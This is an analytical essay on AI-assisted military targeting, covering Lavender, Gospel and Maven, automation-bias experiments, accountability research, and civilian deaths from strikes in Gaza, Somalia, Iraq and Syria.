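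CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to its questions, and Central Command had not answered the news agency AFP when The Straits Times published *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The published accounts don't name the chatbot, and it is unclear whether the analyst read the intercepts before passing on the conclusion.

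If the account is right, the second use of AI, to supply the report's layout, may have done as much damage as the first. People who regularly read intelligence reports learn to take the standard layout as a sign that an analyst has weighed the sources in the usual way. A line at the top disclosing the chatbot's use might have prompted someone to check days earlier, but Schuler notes that American military and intelligence organisations have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

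The officials who stopped the boarding had full operational accountability because they could open the raw intelligence, had just enough time to do so, and had the power to call the operation off. The reason they looked is not public. Boarding a Chinese ship is rare and alarming, so perhaps someone senior asked for the evidence. Officials are less likely to check the evidence for the seven-hundredth building on a day's list of 1,000 targets.

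### Lavender and Gospel

Anonymous Israeli intelligence officers alleged to +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call that officers approved targets on grounds they never saw during Israel's war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. These are the most detailed allegations of this kind, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject them.

*‘A mass assassination factory’*, published by +972 Magazine in November 2023, drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence to describe Habsora, or "the Gospel", a system that marks buildings and can generate targets "almost automatically". *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, says the targeting directorate combined drone footage, intercepted communications, surveillance, open sources and the movements of individuals and groups. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the IDF, had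 said before the war that a machine produced 100 targets a day in 2021, in a place where the army had sometimes produced 50 in a year.

Lavender used mass-surveillance data to rate almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, according to the six officers in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). It learned from the records of known Hamas and Islamic Jihad operatives and looked for similar people. The commander of the intelligence unit 8200 had published, under a pen name, a guide to building such a machine. Its examples of features the machine might use include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phone or address. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he didn't regard as militants. He thought this made the system more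 likely to pick out civilians.

About two weeks into the war, the sources said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand. They found that 90 per cent were correctly linked to Hamas, and the army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw data. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, so a 10 per cent error rate would mean 3,700 were marked wrongly. If the sample was 400, the usual margin of error is about three percentage points either way, so the number could be from 2,600 to 4,800.

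Even that range assumes the sample resembled the later list, which the sources gave reasons to doubt. A senior officer, "B.", said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that broader definitions brought in police and civil defence workers. Suppose the sample came from a list of 20,000 people with 10 per cent errors, and a lower threshold then added 17,000 people with 30 per cent errors. The full list would contain 7,100 wrong names, or 19 per cent. Officers who had heard "90 per cent" would have no way of seeing the change. The sample was also checked for affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government, so a police officer might count as affiliated without belonging to its military wing.

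B. said the remaining human check took him about 20 seconds per target, dozens of times a day. He made sure that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a target entered his family home. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

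The IDF describes these tools very differently. In a reply to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. In a longer account (IDF 2024, last updated in October 2026), it says that Habsora suggests buildings for an analyst to research. The analyst must independently examine the basis for the suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It also says that neither tool may be the sole basis for a target.

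Much of this conflict could be between rules and practice, since a force can have a good procedure and not follow it. The IDF account mostly sets out what its procedures require, while the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war. If an analyst has only 20 seconds to find the intelligence behind a recommendation, it doesn't help much that, as the IDF points out, the tools contain only intelligence the analyst could have found anyway.

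However, the two sides disagree about whether a system rated people, and one of them must be wrong or using words in an unusual way. +972 Magazine obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that the unit ranks the results and sets a threshold, and stressed that people make the final decisions. The lecture makes it hard to believe that the army had no such tool, but it doesn't establish how officers used one in Gaza.

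The six officers who testified are all anonymous, and they don't agree on everything. The article dates the blanket approval to about two weeks into the war, but one officer said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only "the first week or two". The IDF presumably has logs showing how long officers kept each file open and how many suggestions they rejected. It doesn't seem to have published these logs, which would resolve more questions than another statement about procedure.

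### What a human check achieves

Suppose a system recommends 10,000 targets and 1,000 of them are wrong. An officer reviews them all and approves 95 per cent, but has no evidence that separates the right ones from the wrong ones. The officer approves 8,550 right targets and 950 wrong ones. The log contains 500 refusals, but 10 per cent of the approved targets are still wrong.

A second officer also refuses 5 per cent of the right targets but has enough evidence to catch half of the wrong ones. This officer therefore approves 8,550 right targets and 500 wrong ones, so about 5.5 per cent of those approved are errors. The table also includes a check like the one B. described, assuming that 200 of the 1,000 wrong targets are women and all the right ones are men.

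| Check | Right targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Errors among approved targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Refuses 5% of right and wrong alike | 8,550 | 950 | 10% |
| Refuses every woman | 9,000 | 800 | 8.2% |
| Refuses 5% of right and half of wrong | 8,550 | 500 | 5.5% |
| Refuses 5% of right and 90% of wrong | 8,550 | 100 | 1.2% |

In all of these cases, the odds that a target is wrong are 1,000 to 9,000, or 1 to 9, before the check. After approval, they are 1/9 × (*w*/*r*), where *w* is the share of wrong targets the officer approves and *r* is the share of right ones. If *w* and *r* are equal, the odds stay at 1 to 9, however many targets the officer refuses. For the second officer, *w*/*r* is 0.5/0.95, so the odds fall to about 1 to 17.

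To get *w* below *r*, the officer needs a fact that tends to differ between right and wrong targets. The officer can tell from a voice that the person is a woman, but not that a militant gave his phone to his son or brother, which B. said was a common source of mistakes. Baker saw only a label, rank and score, which would have been the same for a launcher as for a rig, so he could do no better than refuse at random.

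This is why a refusal rate is poor evidence of human control. In the table, an officer who refuses 5 per cent of targets at random turns down 500, while the one who refuses only women turns down 200 but leaves fewer errors. To tell useful checks from useless ones, an auditor would have to find out which targets were wrong. Even a check that halves the errors lets 500 through, which may be far too many when each error means striking a house with a family in it.

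### Civilian deaths as a number

Commanders have to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and software can supply the estimate of that harm. +972's sources said the army had replaced this judgment with a preset limit, which let officers kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant without weighing the individual case. B. recalled that the limit fell to five after about a week, which made attacks difficult when the whole family was at home, and that commanders then raised it again. The IDF says its procedures require an individual assessment for every strike and forbid approval by category.

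Militaries set numerical limits on expected civilian deaths before they used machine learning in targeting. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the American campaign against Islamic State, said in 2021 that the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero. A strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of Central Command, so a more senior officer had to consider the hard cases. A standing allowance of 15 removes that step, and nobody has to consider the individual case.

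A single estimate can also hide the range of possible tolls. An expected toll of 10 could mean that ten people are certainly at home, or that the house is equally likely to be empty or to hold 20. Both strikes would pass under a limit of 15, even though the second would exceed it half the time. According to +972 Magazine, automated software miscalculated how many civilians were in each house, and officers sometimes bombed a house when the target wasn't inside.

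Averages can hide errors about the target. Suppose an army strikes ten houses, each holding one supposed militant and ten civilians, and kills everyone, but one of the supposed militants was a civilian. It has killed 101 civilians and nine militants instead of 100 and ten. The averages barely change, but in one house the army killed eleven civilians for no military advantage. That strike could not have been a success, however many civilian deaths the rules allowed.

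Despite these problems, a numerical estimate of deaths is better than guesswork. If a commander writes down "10", an investigator can compare that forecast with the number of people killed, which nobody can do with "acceptable". The comparison works only if the file also records how the staff arrived at 10 and whether they counted phones, beds or people.

### What analysts miss

Supporters of these systems reply that human judgement is worse than critics admit. Analysts get tired, read files in a hurry and see what they expect to see, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. The Cipher Brief's *What AI Can and Can't Do for US Intelligence* argues that AI can point analysts towards patterns and anomalies they would otherwise miss, and that it could have helped link records about al-Qaeda's presence in Iraq. B. made a similar argument when he said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a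 soldier who lost a friend two days ago".

He had a point about grieving soldiers, but his colleagues' account suggests that the army's mood still affected the mechanism's output, because people who wanted more targets could lower the threshold. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that machine learning could in theory make analysts much more accurate, but found no sign that the army had a process for correcting the model during operations.

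The case for software is better when it gives an analyst a lead to follow up, which is how the IDF describes Habsora. A lead can be wrong fairly often and still be useful, since the analyst then checks the evidence. Even a detector weaker than its user can help. If the old figures for tanks are treated as the share of tanks found, analysts miss 16 per cent and Maven misses 40 per cent. If their misses are independent, 6.4 per cent of the tanks (0.16 × 0.40) would escape both. Using both would also produce more false alarms for someone to sort out.

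Software could also look for reasons not to strike. A program that compared the two pictures of the yard might have warned Baker, without showing him the classified intercept, that the vehicle hadn't moved in months, which is odd for a mobile launcher. According to sources cited by Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, American forces used Claude in the Iran war to sift data and flag potential targets. It is unclear whether anyone also had Claude search the same data for signs that a target was civilian.

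The 6.4 per cent figure depends on the analyst studying the picture before the yellow box appears. An analyst who sees the box first may just agree with it. If that happens every time, the analyst and the software together will miss 40 per cent of the tanks, as many as the software would alone.

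## Experiments on whether people correct a wrong recommendation

Researchers can measure how often people simply agree with a recommendation by giving them a task and an adviser, making some of the advice wrong, and counting how many people follow it. Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the software didn't flag it.

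In recent experiments, the share of wrong recommendations that people followed ranged from less than a tenth to more than half. Much of this variation seems to depend on how well people could see the answer for themselves.

### Cadets and civilians

No published experiment seems to have tested whether serving targeting officers catch wrong recommendations. Paul Lushenko's 2025 experiment in the US military asked people to judge descriptions of hypothetical systems, so it measured their trust rather than their mistakes. The closest test, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries, aged 25 or under, who had attended university.

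Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. Then an AI or a human analyst gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. In the easier rounds, they could check the opinion against the picture.

In those rounds the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Both figures look too low, because the totals seem to include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers analysed only the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians.

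Kahn and colleagues don't claim to have shown that West Point's training caused the difference. The civilians were also much worse at the task. In practice rounds with no time limit, they got 52 per cent right, when guessing would have got about 50, while the cadets got 77 per cent. Taking advice can be sensible for someone who is guessing. The difference between the groups remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, which counts in the cadets' favour. But the civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it in 2025 for a little course credit.

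The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was still being tested (8.5 against 4.6 per cent). The paper's tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as its text, so the ratio is more reliable than the percentages. The civilians treated the two advisers almost the same. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign that their trust was well calibrated. But chance decided whether each adviser was right, so the well-tested one was wrong as often as the other. The cadets responded sensibly to an uninformative label, much as Major Baker did when he read "high confidence".

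The civilians came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, and the results fit that. People with the least background in AI changed their answers after its advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most.

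A short introductory course might therefore make officers rely on software more, but the evidence for this is thin. The study compared different people and didn't train anyone, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of its quiz questions about AI correctly, so there were few real experts at the top of the scale. The switching rate also counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. That rise is a better reason for training than the switching rate, because a good reviewer should change their mind when the advice is right.

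### Random advice about whether to kill

People deferred to the recommendation far more often when they had no picture to check their answer against. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They had been reminded in the instructions that mistakes could kill children. The robot told them it could be wrong, and its opinions were random.

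In the first experiment, with 135 people in a laboratory, participants reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so 67 per cent of the time. They changed their decisions on whether to fire about as often. In the first experiment, 72 per cent of initial answers were right, but only 54 per cent of final answers were right after the robot disagreed.

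Participants were more likely to give way when their first answer was wrong. If their initial accuracy was the same in the trials where the robot disagreed, the first experiment's figures imply that they gave up about 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones. The second experiment's percentages don't fit that pattern, although its statistical analysis found the same tendency. Participants were also less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. But half of one's right answers is a lot to lose to a random adviser in exchange for correcting some wrong ones.

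The researchers suggest that participants might have noticed that something was wrong with a robot that disagreed with them half the time. That would have been difficult, because nobody told participants whether they had been right, and they had little to go on except how often the robot disagreed with them. If a person is right 72 per cent of the time and an adviser 90 per cent, and their errors are independent, they will disagree in about 32 per cent of trials. That is about four disagreements in twelve trials, compared with about six for the random robot.

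Many targeting staffs may be in a similar position, since a reviewer doesn't always learn what a strike hit. When the robot agreed with participants, their confidence also rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though its agreement was uninformative. A reviewer who is wrong therefore has even less reason to look again when a machine agrees.

The robot's appearance hardly mattered. In the first experiment, a life-sized humanoid had no more influence than a projection of one. In the second, people reversed their decisions 68 per cent of the time for an animated humanoid and 65 per cent for a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box. These results suggest that a display such as Maven's map could be persuasive without looking human.

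Whether the adviser is a machine may not matter much. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people followed a well-tested human analyst more than any other adviser. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant in a simulated command centre. The cadets then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in a war. When the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, at the expense of civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their answer. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, and 28 of those 30 changed again.

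The dilemma had no correct answer, so the experiment didn't test whether cadets catch errors. It also had no comparison group that answered twice without advice, and some people would probably have changed their answers anyway. The experiment does suggest that months of working together didn't make the cadets treat a robot's advice very differently from a person's. If so, an officer who would defer to Maven might also have deferred to a confident human analyst, and removing the software would not end the habit of deferring.

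### Distrust and experience

People can also ignore good advice. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, some of them bad, became less willing to bet on it over a human, even when they had seen it outperform the human. Holbrook's participants, by contrast, never saw the robot's mistakes. Staff may start to reject sound recommendations if they hear about every software error, or accept nearly everything if they hear about none.

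Kahn and colleagues report that participants distrusted good advice in about 45 per cent of trials in both groups, far more often than they showed automation bias. That figure is probably misleading. The AI was right in only about half of the trials counted, so 45 per cent would mean that people rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. The figure makes sense only if it includes participants who already had the right answer and had nothing to change.

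They also cite the *Vincennes* as a case of distrust, saying that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its output. Aegis didn't identify aircraft types, but the crew would have done better to trust its altitude readings.

Experienced people are better at resisting a wrong recommendation, but they still often follow it. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were right, radiologists at every level of experience got about 80 per cent of the readings right. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced got about 20 per cent right and the most experienced about 46 per cent, though the evidence was visible in the mammograms.

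Research on pilots found that the more experienced ones were more prone to errors of omission. A pilot whose instruments have been right for 10,000 hours has had little practice at noticing when they are wrong. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that a system's interface contributes to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

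A second person may not help either. In a study published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and others compared students who flew simulated missions alone with students who flew in pairs. The pairs were as likely as the individuals to miss problems that the automation had missed (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong instructions (errors of commission). Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, perhaps because people can learn to doubt a message but have nothing to doubt when the software doesn't give one.

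People can also learn mistakes from software. In experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had classified images with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. They also carried the bias over to ambiguous images. An analyst who learned to recognise launchers from Maven's labels might therefore be a poor independent check on them, even with the labels switched off.

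### Who feels responsible

An approver who feels responsible may check more carefully. An experiment with 274 online participants, reported in two papers, tested whether feeling responsible depends on having options. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) has the fuller account. Participants watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as strong wind or a failing battery. They then had up to seven seconds to choose among six actions. Depending on the participant, a simulated AI left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one.

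Participants with one selectable action chose faster and more accurately than the others, but they could hardly choose wrongly, because in the first nine rounds the AI always left the correct action available. The experiment therefore can't show how often people catch an AI's mistakes. The restriction also left participants feeling less autonomous than the others and finding the work less meaningful, and both gaps grew over the session.

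In the tenth round every action led to a crash, and participants then rated their responsibility for it. *Don't blame me* reports that participants with only one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, whose ratings did not differ significantly from one another. Participants with one option did not hold the AI's developer more responsible than the others did.

None of the participants could have saved the drone in that round, but those with several options felt more responsible for the crash. Their sense of responsibility therefore followed the appearance of choice and is not a sign of real control. A headquarters could make its officers feel more responsible by adding a second button, without giving them any more evidence about the target. The paper warns designers against such "pseudo-choices".

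Participants could also reject every action, but did so in less than 2 per cent of the stated 2,800 decisions. The paper's figures for its four conditions add up to 50 such rejections, while its discussion gives 44. We can learn little from this about courage or deference, because rejecting every action would not have saved the drone, whereas refusing would have saved four people in Baker's case.

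Among participants who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous also chose more accurately. Faas and colleagues think this shows the value of considering motivation, but choosing accurately could instead have made participants feel more autonomous. Participants learned after each round whether the drone had survived, and someone who keeps saving it will probably feel more in control.

They also mention a case study of loan officers whose main job had become entering data and passing on an AI's decision to customers. Some began manipulating the data to get the decision they wanted. This gave them back some control, but it would have left a false record for anyone who later asked how the decision was made.

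Military researchers worried about this loss of responsibility long before Maven. Mary Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who became an engineering professor, warned in 2004 that heavy automation, though suited to rigid tasks with reliable systems, is a bad fit for decisions in changing conditions where the aid will sometimes be wrong. In a later paper, *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, she argued that a system that weakens its user's sense of moral agency could erode accountability. She used the term "moral buffer" for the distance an interface can put between people and the harm they do. The drone experiment offers some support for this, although the participants who felt less responsible had good reason to, since they had nothing to decide.

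### Accountable for what

Holding people accountable for the result could reduce automation bias if it makes them check more. Much of the evidence comes from a 1990s research programme, partly funded by NASA, that ran parallel studies of students and professional pilots (*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* describes the plan). One of the programme's experiments shows why it matters what people are held accountable for.

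In *Automation*, Skitka reports a test of 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. They had to keep a marker on a moving target, report when they passed points on a map and respond when gauges went into the red. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. They were told that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

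The table gives the average number of events each group handled correctly. The figures for the last two kinds of event come partly from subtracting one published average from another.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

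Students followed the aid's wrong instructions about two-thirds of the time, though the correct reading was on the same screen. They did so despite underestimating the aid: on average they guessed that it caught 81 per cent of events, when it caught 94 per cent.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall than those without it. They gave about 0.13 more correct responses per event when the aid was right and about 0.52 fewer when it failed. At those rates, the aid would have improved their total as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five. A student who cared only about the total therefore had a good reason to follow the aid and not check the gauges closely.

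Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick then tested accountability in a study published in 2000. Some students had to answer for their overall performance, some for the accuracy of their decisions, and others for their speed or for how well they followed the moving target. Students who answered for accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias, but answering for speed or tracking didn't bring the same benefit. Looking at a gauge takes time and draws attention away from the target, which would explain the difference.

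Holding people accountable can leave the bias unchanged if they answer for the wrong thing. An officer who must justify any targets left unreviewed at the end of each shift is accountable for speed, whatever judgement the regulations require. Making the students answer for overall performance worked about as well as making them answer for accuracy, but that may not carry over to targeting, because the simulator counted every event as one point. Scored that way, a staff that approved 1,000 targets in a day, 20 of them civilian, would get 98 per cent, and a commander who looked at the total might be satisfied.

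Holding officers responsible for accuracy is difficult because they can err by approving a civilian target or by rejecting a real launcher. If they answer only for the civilian targets they approve, their safest course is to refuse anything doubtful, which will let real launchers escape, while officers who answer only for escaped launchers will approve almost everything. An armed force that wants them to weigh both mistakes has to review both, but a missed launcher usually comes to light much sooner, when it fires.

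The results for professionals are less promising than those for students. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues asked pilots who were used to computerised cockpits to fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

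A researcher's instruction may add little because professional pilots already answer to an airline and a regulator, and their own lives are at stake. The study also had only 25 pilots, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The pattern among pilots who felt accountable emerged only when the researchers looked back through the data. Careful people may both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case encouraging people to feel accountable wouldn't make them check.

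Research outside aviation suggests that the audience matters too. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People think more carefully when they know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose opinion they don't know, and which cares about accuracy and how they reached the decision rather than about a particular outcome. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it, and those who learn of the audience only after deciding tend to defend what they have done.

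An officer who approves targets for a general known to want more of them does not meet the condition that the audience's opinion be unknown. An inquiry after a bad strike meets the condition about timing only if officers expected it when they made the decision. An officer comes closer to meeting all the conditions if a colleague may ask tomorrow about any of today's approvals, including the ones that went well, and the officer knows this. The colleague could ask what the officer looked at and what would have changed the decision. This combines the experiments' lesson about accuracy with Lerner and Tetlock's about method, but nobody seems to have tested it on a targeting staff. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, notes how little research there is on accountability in any work with automation.

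Holding the students accountable could work because they had accurate gauges to check. Baker had only an undated picture and a label. Holding him accountable for accuracy would have given him a reason to look harder, but no better evidence. It might have led him to telephone someone or to refuse targets at random. Formal accountability can encourage officers to use the knowledge, time and power they have, but it doesn't give them more.

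### From the laboratory to the command post

It isn't safe to apply these percentages to a headquarters, because the adviser in the experiments by Holbrook and by Horowitz and Kahn was random and therefore often wrong. Real targeting software should be right much more often, which could make people worse at catching its mistakes. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people missed more errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A cadet who catches most wrong answers in a ten-round test might miss a single wrong answer among 300 near the end of a night shift.

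Other differences give officers in a command post a better chance of correcting a wrong recommendation. Most participants worked alone, for less than an hour, on a task they had just learned, and many had only seconds to answer. A targeting officer may have minutes or hours, a telephone, a lawyer, years of practice and colleagues who can voice disagreement. Unlike the students in the experiments, however, an officer who rejects a recommendation may be contradicting a superior who has already endorsed it.

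The advisers were simulated as well. They delivered a verdict or greyed out a button, and participants couldn't question them. An officer can ask a language model why it described a vehicle as a launcher, and the reply might lead the officer to the old photograph or only make the mistake more convincing. Experiments with fixed verdicts can't show which happens more often.

Holbrook and colleagues say that their task did not resemble real military procedures, although its participants seem to have taken it seriously. A participant who chose wrongly hurt nobody and went on to the next picture. Fear of killing civilians could make a real officer slower and more careful, while fear of letting a missile crew escape could make the officer faster and less careful.

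## Errors that cannot be undone and the inquiries that follow

A bank that wrongly refuses someone a loan can still lend them the money next month. American lenders must give their reasons if an applicant asks, so the applicant can correct a mistake in the credit file, complain to a regulator or try another bank. Some of the damage may last, as when a family loses the house they wanted to buy, but the applicant is alive to object and the bank still has the file that shows its mistake.

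The four drillers in Major Baker's yard didn't know anyone was considering an attack on them, so they couldn't object beforehand, and nobody can reverse the attack now. Their families may not know which country fired. A payment might help the families, but as Crootof points out, neither international nor domestic law gives victims a remedy for accidental harm in war.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose that, compared with not striking, hitting a real launcher is a gain of *B* for the attacking force and hitting civilians is a loss of *C*. If the target is a launcher with probability *p* and civilians otherwise, the average gain from a strike is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. Striking is better than not striking only if *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*).

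Let *B* be 1 and *C* be 20, so that one wrongful strike cancels out twenty good ones. The threshold is then 20/21, or 95.2 per cent. An officer who is 96 per cent sure is just above it, and the expected value of a strike is 0.96 × 1 − 0.04 × 20 = 0.16.

She may also be able to wait. Suppose the next satellite image will show for certain what the vehicle is, but there is a 30 per cent chance it will have driven away by then. If it is a launcher and it stays, she strikes it, and if it is a rig, she leaves it alone. Waiting is worth 0.96 × 0.70 × 1 = 0.67, about four times as much as striking now. Striking now would be better only if the chance of losing the target were above 83 per cent.

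In general, if *q* is the chance of losing the target, waiting is better when (1 − *p*)*C* is greater than *qpB*. With these numbers, waiting is better until the officer is 98.5 per cent sure. Between 95.2 and 98.5 per cent, an officer who can only approve or refuse should approve, while an officer who can also wait should wait. Software that doesn't offer the option to wait can therefore lead a careful officer to approve when waiting would be better.

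Real images are seldom decisive, but waiting for this one would be worthwhile even if it exposed only 80 per cent of rigs. The value of waiting would then be 0.70 × (0.96 − 0.04 × 0.20 × 20) = 0.56.

Striking now becomes the better choice if the target is more urgent. If the launcher is about to fire on a town, *B* might be 10, and striking now is worth 8.8 against 6.7 for waiting. Acting at once is also better when a mistake can be corrected, because *C* is then small. With *B* and *C* both at 1, acting at once is worth 0.92 and waiting 0.67, which is roughly why a bank can reasonably decide quickly.

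Some legal duties apply whatever this sum comes to. An officer must take feasible precautions, and she may not attack people she believes to be civilians, however large the military gain. The rule on proportionality does require weighing civilian deaths against military advantage, but it concerns civilians near a military target, not the chance that the target is itself civilian. The sum also sets the army's gains against the losses of families who share in none of those gains. Whoever chooses the value of *C* also largely determines the result. If *C* is 5 instead of 20, striking at once comes out ahead, 0.76 to 0.67.

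The law and the arithmetic probably lead to the same conclusion, that Baker should have held the target until the next pass unless the supposed launcher was about to fire.

### Wrong strikes that look like successes

A burnt drilling rig looks much like a burnt launcher from above. The damage assessor sees a wrecked vehicle in the right place and records a destroyed launcher. The commander reads that the strike succeeded, and if developers later use the file to retrain the detection model, they train it on a picture of a rig labelled "launcher". Unless someone looks for the error, the mistaken strike counts as evidence that the system works.

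A similar error occurred in Somalia, with no known role for AI, when an American air strike hit a vehicle near the town of El Buur on 1 April 2018. US Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, then admitted a year later that two of the dead were a woman and a child (The Intercept, 2019). They were Luul Dahir Mohamed, 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam. They had accepted a lift from some men on their way to visit Luul's brother (Pulitzer Center, 2023). A reporter who met the family wrote in The Nation's *The US Military Ignores and Neglects the Civilian Victims* that they were still waiting, years later, for the Pentagon to contact them about an apology and compensation.

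Airwars, a British group that records civilian deaths from air strikes, estimates in *US Forces in Somalia* that American forces have killed between 91 and 167 civilians there since 2007. US forces have confirmed five. If the lowest estimate is right, that is about one death in 18, and a commander who relied on the official count would badly underestimate the danger to civilians. The public now has less information because Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. It has carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

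### Maven's first years in Somalia

Somalia was also one of the first places where American forces used Maven. *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation (Shabibi, 2026), compares the two years before Maven's computer vision arrived in December 2017 with the two years after.

Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes in the first period and 153 in the second. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

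Most of the extra deaths came from the extra strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 extra deaths reflect the larger number of strikes and about 19 reflect a higher toll per strike. The share of harmful strikes rose from 14 to 20 per cent, but this could easily be chance because the numbers are small, at about nine of 64 strikes and about 31 of 153.

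The study neither claims nor can show that Maven caused any of this. Before March 2017, commanders needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt. That month, the Trump administration declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", relaxed this rule and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The "before" period therefore includes more than eight months under the looser rules, which makes it hard to separate their effect from the software's. The military also came to use more private contractors.

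The study does undermine the claim that early Maven made strikes safer. If Maven had greatly reduced mistakes, the figures would probably show some sign of it, though looser rules could have hidden a modest improvement.

A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, in the same months and under the same rules. Only the Pentagon could supply the data, and it may not have them. In February 2024 an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Central Command's chief technology officer had said that Maven helped identify targets in that night's attacks, which hit more than 85 targets. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when reporters asked about his death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played any part in the targeting. The command then said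 it had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the officer had described.

Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the US military's civilian harm assessments and reports that these assessments have not examined the technology used in choosing targets. So even when the military admits a death, Maven's developers may never learn that their model contributed to it. Al-Rawi's family received a letter of condolence that didn't describe the strike, and his brother says they received no money from the military.

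Shabibi describes an earlier case in the Syrian village of Barisha, during the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The public learned of Maven's role only in 2026, from Katrina Manson's book on the project.

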